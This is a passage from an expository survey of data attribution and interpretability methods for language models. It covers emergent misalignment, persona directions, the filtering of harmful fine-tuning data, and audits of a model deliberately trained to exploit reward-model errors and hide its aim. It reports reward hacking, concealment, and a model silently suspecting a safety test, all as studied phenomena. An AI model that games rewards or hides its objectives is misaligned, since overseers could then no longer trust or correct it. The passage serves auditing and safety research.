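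*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains a model on Wikipedia, restricts updates from biology articles to reserved parameters, and then removes the biology knowledge. This balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge better than filtering out the biology articles before training, even when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Unlabelled examples of the unwanted material also mainly updated the reserved parameters, so the method can catch some text that a filter would miss. But developers must still decide before training which subjects they may later want to remove.

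## Fine-tuning data traced to internal directions for malice and refusal

Developers can reserve neurons for biology because they know what a model learns from a biology article, but the effects of fine-tuning data can be much harder to predict. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws, and the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training data makes a model broadly malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the flawed code was framed as material for a security course, and it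 did not arise from secure code (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

This output is hard to explain with data attribution, because none of the training answers praises a dictator and so none resembles it. An internal direction could connect the training data to the output if fine-tuning on flawed code strengthens the direction and the direction then produces the malice.

### Finding the directions

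Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a link in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents and ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning raised their average activation on 44 test prompts. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 by adding the latent's direction to the model's activations, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which activates in ordinary text on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

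In their explanation, a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making flawed code or bad advice more likely, but it also makes the model misbehave in other ways. The latent's activation can also rise before misalignment appears. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the activation rose substantially while the misalignment score stayed at zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

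Researchers at Anthropic published a related method, persona vectors, in the same year, which starts from a written description of a trait such as malice or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is a concept direction found by the usual subtraction of averages, and developers can monitor it while a model runs or use it to screen training data.

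Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment needs such directions. Before fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf found the directions by having it read the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the reckless-versus-cautious directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Learning from this data therefore depended on the directions, but they may carry more than the broad malice.

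### From a test answer to a direction

To find the training examples responsible for a malicious answer, an ordinary influence function takes the loss on that answer as its target. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use the activation of a concept direction instead. If $v$ is the direction and $a(x)$ the activation at its layer on input $x$, the target is the projection $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$, and the influence of a training example $z$ is

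$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ should strengthen the direction on the test input. (Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign from this formula, but the steps below require it.) Mechanistic Data Attribution also replaces the test loss with an internal quantity, but it lets only one component's parameters change.

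This costs about as much as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores from it, beginning with the chain rule. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters, and $g(z)$ the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Then

$$\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}}) = J(x_{\text{test}})^\top v, \qquad \nabla_\theta L(z) = J(z)^\top g(z)$$

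The second equation leaves out parameters in later layers, which affect the loss, but not through this activation. They cannot affect $f_v$, so they drop out of the product after the next step.

**Ignore the curvature.** Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^\top J(x_{\text{test}})\, J(z)^\top g(z)$$

This discards the resistance of the other training examples, the same omission that gave wrong attributions for Koh and Liang's digit classifier.

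**Assume perfect transfer.** The product $J(x_{\text{test}})\,J(z)^\top$ describes how a parameter change that moves the activation on the training example also moves it on the test input. Replacing this product with the identity matrix leaves

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^\top g(z)$$

The test input has now disappeared, so the score is the same whether the question is about revenge or recipes.

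**Replace the gradient with a difference between answers.** The vector $-g(z)$ points in the direction that would lower the loss on $z$. Suppose that $z$ consists of a prompt $x$ and a training answer $y$, and that the model would currently answer $y'$. Kowal and colleagues take the loss gradient to be roughly proportional to the gap between the activations on the two answers, which gives the projection difference:

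$$v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

The persona vectors work had already proposed this score for screening data. The step is more an intuition than a derivation, because the two vectors may point in different directions.

The vector filter drops the model's own answer and keeps only $v^\top a(x,y)$, so the model no longer has to write an answer to every training prompt. The ranking stays the same only if the model's own answers all have about the same projection onto $v$.

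The last step can reverse a ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. A training answer containing a villain's speech projects 6 onto the malice direction, and the model's own answer would project 5. A training answer to a tax question projects 3, and the model's own answer would project 0. The vector filter ranks the villain's speech first, by 6 to 3, but the projection difference ranks the tax answer first, by 3 to 1, because training on it would change the model more.

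| Method | Needs gradients | Uses the test input | Uses the model's own answer to the training prompt | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Yes | Yes | No | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Yes | Yes | No | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | No | No | Yes | 142 |
| Vector filter | No | No | No | 57 |

The times for the first two methods exclude the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

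### Filtering the data and training again

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used four datasets: biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and school maths problems with wrong solutions. Half of the examples in each dataset were sound. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones and trained again. A language model then judged how malicious the new model's answers were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

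Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for malice in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a malice score near 1, while training on only the top-ranked examples gave a score about ten times as high.

The low-compute filters beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad training answers resemble the malicious answers that the judge is used to detect. On the maths problems, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to identify harmful examples. A wrong sum does not look malicious, so the model's activations on it may barely project onto the malice direction even if training on it makes the model worse. The assumption of perfect transfer should fail in cases like this.

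The advantage of Concept Influence is less consistent for other traits. For sycophancy in the same model, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting what the model would have said anyway helped because the model was already fairly sycophantic. In their abstract, they also describe the performance of Concept Influence as "comparable" to that of ordinary influence functions, which is more modest than their description in the results.

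The next experiment used OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on the English part raised its capability score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same capability score, with a malice score of 0.8. Some of this improvement may come from using less data, since malice rose with the amount of training data, so the fair comparison is with a random 5%. All these malice scores are also close to the bottom of a 100-point scale. The result is still a practical reason to use the vector filter, the method that needs the least compute, when the unwanted trait is visible in the text.

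All of these scores require someone to name the trait first. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a screening test that projected training data for teaching false facts onto eight persona directions. Only the sycophancy direction distinguished the two kinds of training data for all seven facts, and the test could not flag a problem outside the eight traits.

Comparing models before and after training can reduce this dependence. Kowal and colleagues trained a story-writing model to produce hostile output in response to a trigger. Without using any knowledge of the trigger, they looked for latents that appeared only after this training and ranked training examples by their influence on those latents. The average precision was about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. The model had only 33 million parameters, and half of the examples contained the trigger, so real data would be a much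 harder test.

### Two clusters of scores

The rankings fell into two overlapping groups. The first group contains the methods that use the direction, which are Concept Influence, the projection difference and the vector filter. These generally correlated more with one another than the latter two did with ordinary influence functions. The second group contains the two gradient-based methods, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, which had correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except medical advice. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based methods and the two filters measure different notions of influence. Gradient-based methods estimate the effect of reweighting an example, whereas the filters measure how well an example lines up with the direction before any fine-tuning.

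That reading is plausible, but the vector filter differs from an ordinary influence function in both its target and its method of estimation. Concept Influence shares its target with the vector filter and its method with the influence function, and it correlates with both. The correlations therefore don't show which difference matters more or which ranking is right. On the maths data, the methods gave different predictions about which examples to remove, and retraining supported the gradient-based predictions.

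The effect of the choice of target is clearest in one example. When asked how to get revenge, a fine-tuned model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the SAE latents they activated and added up the influence in each group. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest, while Concept Influence favored groups about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

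An ordinary influence function surfaces generic topics because its target is the loss on the whole answer, to which every word contributes. A training example that makes "privacy" or "laws" more likely therefore gets credit even if it has nothing to do with revenge. This accounts for the legal terms, but not obviously for tax or food, which the printed answer doesn't mention. Projecting onto the malice direction removes any change in the activation at right angles to it, which should include most of the difference between legal and other vocabulary.

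When Kowal and colleagues filtered out whole groups instead of individual examples, the groups chosen by Concept Influence had a stronger effect on malice. They also report that the top group under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under ordinary influence functions. That ratio means little, because the first score is in units of activation and the second is in units of loss.

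### Bad examples that matter more than others

When half the answers in a dataset are sound, a filter can succeed just by separating good answers from bad ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of career advice, all of them bad. They targeted the model's judged answers rather than a concept direction, and trained 12 models for each filtering method.

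| Advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The examples were therefore not interchangeable. Paulo and colleagues also split the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally rose from the lowest-influence group to the highest, so the scores were informative across the whole dataset and not only at the extremes.

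Paulo and colleagues report that influence functions were a better filter than a harmfulness classifier, even though the classifier separated good from bad advice almost perfectly in a mixture of the two, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for influence functions. An answer's apparent harmfulness evidently differs from the harm it does when a model learns from it.

They could not explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing data by those qualities had less effect than choosing it by influence. Influence may partly reflect how strongly an example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

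The size of an example's gradient is another possible explanation. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with a planted behaviour and found that gradient size alone reproduced most of gradient-based attribution's apparent precision in identifying the responsible training steps. Paulo and colleagues' results seem less vulnerable, because a version of their score that uses only the angle between gradients, not their size, did almost as well as influence functions.

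Rankings also transferred poorly between models. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Filtering with another model's scores usually worked, but less well, so it is better to compute influence scores on the model for which the data is being cleaned.

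### Text that activates a direction without teaching the behaviour

If a malicious character comes from pretraining, the same methods might identify the text the model learned it from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found latents whose activation rose during bad fine-tuning and confirmed by steering that some of them cause misalignment. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

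They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated a given latent. This method is essentially a vector filter. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 documents for a latent raised that latent's activation in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking predicted the internal change well.

It did not predict the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues turned documents for three of the latents into prompts and answers, keeping the original content and tone. No model trained on these gave misaligned answers more than 4.6% of the time, and 32% of the answers from the model that reached 4.6% were incoherent. When Gemma 3 was instead trained on new questions and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent. New questions and answers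 based on random documents gave 4.0% at the same learning rate.

Both the content and the form of the documents therefore mattered. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the form mattered because of the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text. A rise in a latent's activation is not enough by itself to test data attribution, since the behaviour may not follow. The ranking also doesn't show that the documents originally taught the model the latent. Vetter and colleagues searched a substitute dataset because the models' real pretraining data is not public.

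Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different limit to projections in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They took the training answers with the highest projections onto an "unanswerable" direction and rewrote them so that they no longer abstained. This weakened abstention about as much as rewriting examples chosen by influence functions. Rewriting the high-projection answers to abstain strengthened it much less, probably because many of them abstained already. A projection finds examples that already show a trait, so it is more useful for removing the trait than for adding it.

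The same study complicates the use of deletion as a test. Luo and colleagues selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data by influence. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting their answers had strong ones. They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter model, measuring safety with a benchmark called HarmBench:

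| Change to the training data | Chosen by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Examples deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Influence functions ranked the examples in the middle column as most helpful to refusal. Deleting them did no more damage than deleting random ones, which would normally count against the ranking, but rewriting them did far more damage. The remaining data may have taught refusal well enough without the deleted examples, whereas rewritten examples teach the opposite. Paulo and colleagues may have seen clearer effects from deletion because they removed a fifth of the data.

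### Splitting refusal into 75 latents

A single direction gives each training example one score for refusal as a whole. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr instead ask which subjects an example teaches a model to refuse. They chose 75 SAE latents in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct whose average activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a ridge regression that predicts refusal from those latents:

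$$W = U^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I$$

Each row of $X$ holds the 75 activations on one evaluation prompt, and $Y$ holds the log-probability that the reply begins with "I can't". The coefficients $W$ form a simplified model of how refusal depends on the latents. They attribute changes in this simplified model, not in the language model itself, to training data.

To score a training example, they take one gradient step on it and measure two changes. The language model may represent the evaluation prompts differently, which changes $X$ by $\Delta X$, or become more or less inclined to refuse them, which changes $Y$ by $\Delta Y$. To first order, the coefficients change by

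$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\big(\Delta X^\top R - X^\top \Delta X\, W\big) + U^{-1}X^\top \Delta Y$$

Here $R = Y - XW$ holds the surrogate's errors on the evaluation prompts. The first term is the effect of changed activations, and the second is the effect of changed refusal tendency. The second term has the same form as the label decomposition in the two-input model, with refusal scores in place of labels.

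Habibi and colleagues applied this method to 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. One latent responds to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. Both kinds of example changed its activation by about the same amount, but the refusals raised the model's refusal tendency more, so they had more influence on the latent's coefficient. Individual examples often had side effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog pushed the latent for violent scenes towards refusal, as intended. It also pushed a latent for demeaning requests about protected groups towards refusal and a latent for copyright questions towards compliance.

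These side effects suggested a way to clean the training data. Two of the researchers reviewed 48 refusals with unexpected influence scores and removed the 34 for which none of the ten most affected latents was both relevant to the request and pushed in the right direction. An automatic filter based only on the overall influence score removed 86 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on each version of the data and had another language model judge its replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts of refused prompts below follow from the published precision and recall.

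| Training data | Refusals in the data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | n/a | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 50% | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Automatic filter | 46% | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Human-reviewed filter | 40% | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The reviewed filter raised accuracy by 4.5 points over training on all the examples, or nine prompts out of 200. The model refused ten fewer harmless prompts, but also one fewer harmful prompt. Every example the reviewers removed was a refusal, and accuracy rose as the share of refusals in the data fell, so removing 34 refusals at random might have helped just as much. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control and trained each version only once.

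The surrogate also fits the model poorly. On the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts used for the cleaning experiment, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always predicting compliance. It improved more on the baseline for a balanced set of harmful prompts, scoring 63.9% against 50%, so the latents contain some information about refusal. But an example can affect refusal in many ways that the surrogate would miss.

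Its coefficients are also hard to interpret. In most of the fits, the largest positive coefficient belongs to a latent for general informational requests, even though that latent is associated with *less* refusal. Habibi and colleagues think this coefficient offsets others. Many latents for harmful content have negative coefficients because the original model often complies with requests involving such content.

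Those negative coefficients cause a problem for the filters. The overall influence score is the sum of $\Delta W_j W_j$ over the latents, so it is positive when an example reinforces the existing coefficients. The automatic filter treats a positive score as a push towards refusal, but an example that taught the model to refuse ethnic stereotyping would raise a negative coefficient towards zero and lower the score. The reviewers also drew their 48 candidates from refusals with unexpected scores, so some of the removed examples may have been teaching the intended behaviour.

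Habibi and colleagues had a better-tested target available, a single refusal direction they had found in the same layer before choosing the latents. Removing it stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones. Concept Influence could score the same 200 examples against that direction, though it would not show which subjects each example affected. If the two methods disagreed about an example, retraining once without it and once without a random refusal would help determine which score to trust.

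## From an audit finding inside a model to its training data

Habibi and colleagues knew they were studying refusal before they looked at any training data. An auditor who sees a model do something odd often has no such starting point, but can look for a possible cause in the model's activations and then check it against the training data.

### A model with a planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a trial of this approach by Marks and colleagues. Developers train chatbots to earn high scores from reward models, which score replies the way a human judge would. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through synthetic documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why. The finished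 model also exploited the other five. The only thing those five share with the 47 is that the documents list them as reward-model errors, so the model had probably learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. They had to explain one of its odd habits and list others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data. This is weak evidence about the value of data access in general, because there were so few teams and they also differed in their access to the model. But the successful teams all found the small set of documents about reward-model errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

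The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the SAE latents this activated, and found one that responded to training text about reward-model errors. Anthropic then found the documents equally well without using the model's internals, by entering the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. The search worked because both the sentence and the documents were about unwanted AI behaviour. The SAE result was therefore less clearly a case of extracting a secret from the model than it first appeared.

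The SAE did help when the starting point was the behaviour itself. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette returns recipes. But some of the latents active while the model wrote such a recipe were for reward-model errors, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. These latents linked the behaviour to documents that did not resemble it, and those documents contained the other 51 errors.

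### Searching and comparing datasets with latents

Latents can also index a dataset. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) passes each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and represents it by the activations of the SAE's 65,536 latents. Most latents have short descriptions, so each text becomes a list of scores on named properties. To compare two datasets, a researcher looks for latents that are active more often in one than in the other. The same scores can retrieve texts by tone or style of reasoning, which ordinary semantic search handles less well because it mostly matches topics.

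In a preliminary version of this work, the researchers planted texts with an unusual combination of properties in a collection of 10,000. They could find the combination, even when only ten texts contained it, by looking for pairs of latents that occurred together more often than expected. A language model that read the whole collection did not reliably find such combinations. The latents were less useful for grouping tweets by sentiment or emotion, where the groups did not match the human labels.

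The reader model doesn't have to be the audited model, which makes the method convenient but limits what it can prove. For example, the method can show that a fine-tuning dataset contains an unusual amount of flattery, but not that the audited model learned anything from it. In the omelette case, by contrast, the latents came from the audited model's own activations.

### Translating activations into text and back

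Someone has to interpret each SAE latent, and an SAE can miss concepts that were rare in its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an alternative that gives interpretations in ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone.

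The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token. The activation $h$ takes the placeholder's position, and the verbaliser writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor reads $z$ and outputs an estimate $R(z)$. Training minimises the average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to a small reconstruction error. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

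This loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by fine-tuning both parts on summaries of text passages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each summary by reading the passage and guessing what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty then limits how far the verbaliser drifts from this style.

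Like a probe, an NLA describes what an activation may contain without measuring whether the model uses it. To test that, a researcher can edit the explanation and reconstruct an activation from each version. The difference gives a direction for steering the model:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad h \to h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

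### English prompts with Russian replies

The clearest case of an explanation leading to training data came from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA explanations described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts they examined next, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the reply switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

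This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. A model trained on such examples could predict the reply better by picking up traces of the original language in the prompt, which is the inference the explanations described. They later found training data that matched this guess.

The search could have found nothing, so the match supports the explanation. But an engineer who saw Russian replies to English prompts could have found the mismatched pairs without an NLA, by running a language detector over the fine-tuning data. The explanations also suggested why the pairs were mismatched, because they pointed to translated prompts rather than, say, accidentally shuffled pairs.

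Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), states that this data *caused* the behaviour. The paper claims only that the data corroborated the hypothesis. Establishing that the data caused the behaviour would take a retraining test.

The paper reports that explanations helped trace another odd behaviour to its training data. It also applies NLAs to "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its working repeatedly gave 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. An auditor with that suspicion could search the data directly, so this case is a weaker test of whether NLAs can produce new hypotheses.

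In other case studies, the researchers checked the explanations by means other than a data search:

| Behaviour | What the explanations suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A rigged tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict | The model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that | Gradient-based attribution to SAE latents found a stronger link to the earlier answer than to the tool's result |
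| The user asked for an odd number and the model gave an even one, which its system prompt said would earn a reward | The model had registered the reward | Steering with "reward" changed to "penalty" produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction |
| The model showed no sign in its replies of recognising a safety test | The model suspected a test | Steering and more realistic prompts generally moved the measured suspicion in the expected direction |

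### An audit with and without training data

To measure how much NLAs help, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the planted objective. This time the auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the setting, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The agent succeeded if it showed that the model's odd habits were ones the model had learned about as known errors in reward models.

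Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read explanations that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. This is an advance because the 2025 audit had made access to the data look essential, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs.

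NLAs also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. But agents did better when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the documents about reward-model errors. A query such as "reward model" found those documents almost immediately. Agents with access to everything tended to search the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, apparently because they assumed the problem came from there. The NLA didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining text. It was most useful when the auditor had no data or didn't know where to look.

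The researchers trained the NLA on generic text that did not include the planted documents, but the test still favoured it because the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model. Its weights already contained what the documents had taught, so it might mention reward-model errors even when the activation does not encode them. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that explanations can reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge. A useful control would be to give this verbaliser activations from the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never seen the documents. Any remaining mentions of reward-model errors would have to come from the verbaliser.

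The choice of layer also helped, because earlier work had already found a latent for reward-model errors at the layer the researchers used. An NLA trained at a later layer produced text that mentioned particular habits but not the errors that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to choose a layer without such earlier work or use more compute to train several NLAs.

### Good reconstruction from false statements

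NLA explanations often include false statements about the text the model has just read. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of statements about the theme of a passage were accurate, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. Readers can check these statements against the passage, but they can't check statements about what the model was thinking in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to statements that recur across several tokens, and confirming findings by other methods.

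A 2026 replication on the open model Qwen2.5-7B tested how much the starting summaries matter. The researchers trained one NLA normally and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. Claude then judged how many of the NLAs' statements were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | Plausible statements after |
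|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The normal NLA was only somewhat better, with over 92% implausible, and reinforcement learning had made it worse. The reconstructor may have relied on a few accurate details. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. False statements can also help the reconstructor if they vary with the passage's subject in a way it can learn.

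Training did remove some kinds of bias. When Claude included praise of ancient Carthage in the summaries, the praise almost vanished from the explanations within 200 training steps. It took up space and didn't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out false explanations. Let $\sigma$ be any consistent, reversible rewriting of the explanations, such as swapping "Russian" and "Spanish" wherever they occur. If the reconstructor undoes the swap before it reads the text, then

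$$R'(\sigma(z)) = R(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = R(z)$$

The error is exactly the same as before, but an auditor would now look for Spanish training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) similarly argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

Real NLAs, however, don't seem to use a private code of this kind. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found no sign of a private code in the Qwen NLA, though there was some in one for Gemma-3-12B. But an explanation in plain English can still be false, and explanations from both NLAs were a poor guide to the truth in Denamganaï's tests. A language model read the explanations and had to pick the true description of a conversation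 from a set that included close but false alternatives. It scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, on a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect. When it read the conversations themselves, it scored 92% to 100%.

Another of Denamganaï's tests is closer to what an auditor needs because it concerns why a model gave its answer. Some prompts contained a hint, and runs without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B are much smaller than Opus 4.6, so the Opus explanations may be better. Still, a fluent account of a model's reasons is not enough on its own.

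Lek and colleagues confirm that NLAs confabulate but argue that their explanations are still useful. In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of statements were unsupported or contradicted by the passage. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, the share of false or unsupported statements grew as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly flat in theirs. Lek and colleagues propose rewarding an explanation for how well it narrows down the whole range of possible activations, instead of only their average. This reward limited the growth in confabulation and kept most of the gain in usefulness, but it still doesn't check statements against the passage.

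### What a match in the training data proves

An auditor can work with a tool that is often wrong if there is a good way to check its suggestions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the guesses an NLA inspires about training data are correct, and that a search finds matching examples for 90% of the correct ones. If the guess is specific, a search might find a match for only 5% of the wrong ones. The probability that a guess with a match is correct is then

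$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.82$$

If the guess is only that the training data contains text about Russia, a search will find some whether or not that text explains the behaviour. If a match is 90% likely either way, finding one leaves the probability of the explanation at 20%. A pretraining corpus contains something about almost every subject, so the guess must be specific enough that a search could fail to find a match. A guess that the data pairs English prompts with untranslated replies meets that standard much better than a general theme does.

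For vaguer suggestions, the auditor needs a base rate. The auditor can run the same search with explanations taken from unrelated transcripts and see how often these also find a match. SAE latents can also be used to check whether the suspected property is more common in the suspect dataset than in a comparable one. A failed search also needs careful interpretation, because the benchmark agents often searched the wrong part of the training data, and Anthropic points out that some misaligned behaviour may not come from any specific data.

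Finding the data still doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour from it. In the Russian case, an influence function could target the log-probability of the Russian reply or, as in Concept Influence, the activation of a direction for the user's supposed language. If the malformed pairs are responsible, they should rank above ordinary fine-tuning examples. Anthropic could then retrain the model once without those pairs and once without the same number of random ones. Translating the replies into English might fix the behaviour better than deleting the pairs, but it would be a weaker test of whether the pairs caused it. The translated pairs would teach the model to answer English prompts in English, which could stop the switching even if it had come from other data.

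## A language model built to report all three attributions

Julius Adebayo, who led the X-ray study of unknown shortcuts, later supervised work on a language model designed to come with its own explanations. Guide Labs, an AI company, released the model in February 2026. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls the model the first interpretable one that can trace any token it generates to its prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. These are forms of feature, component and data attribution, respectively.

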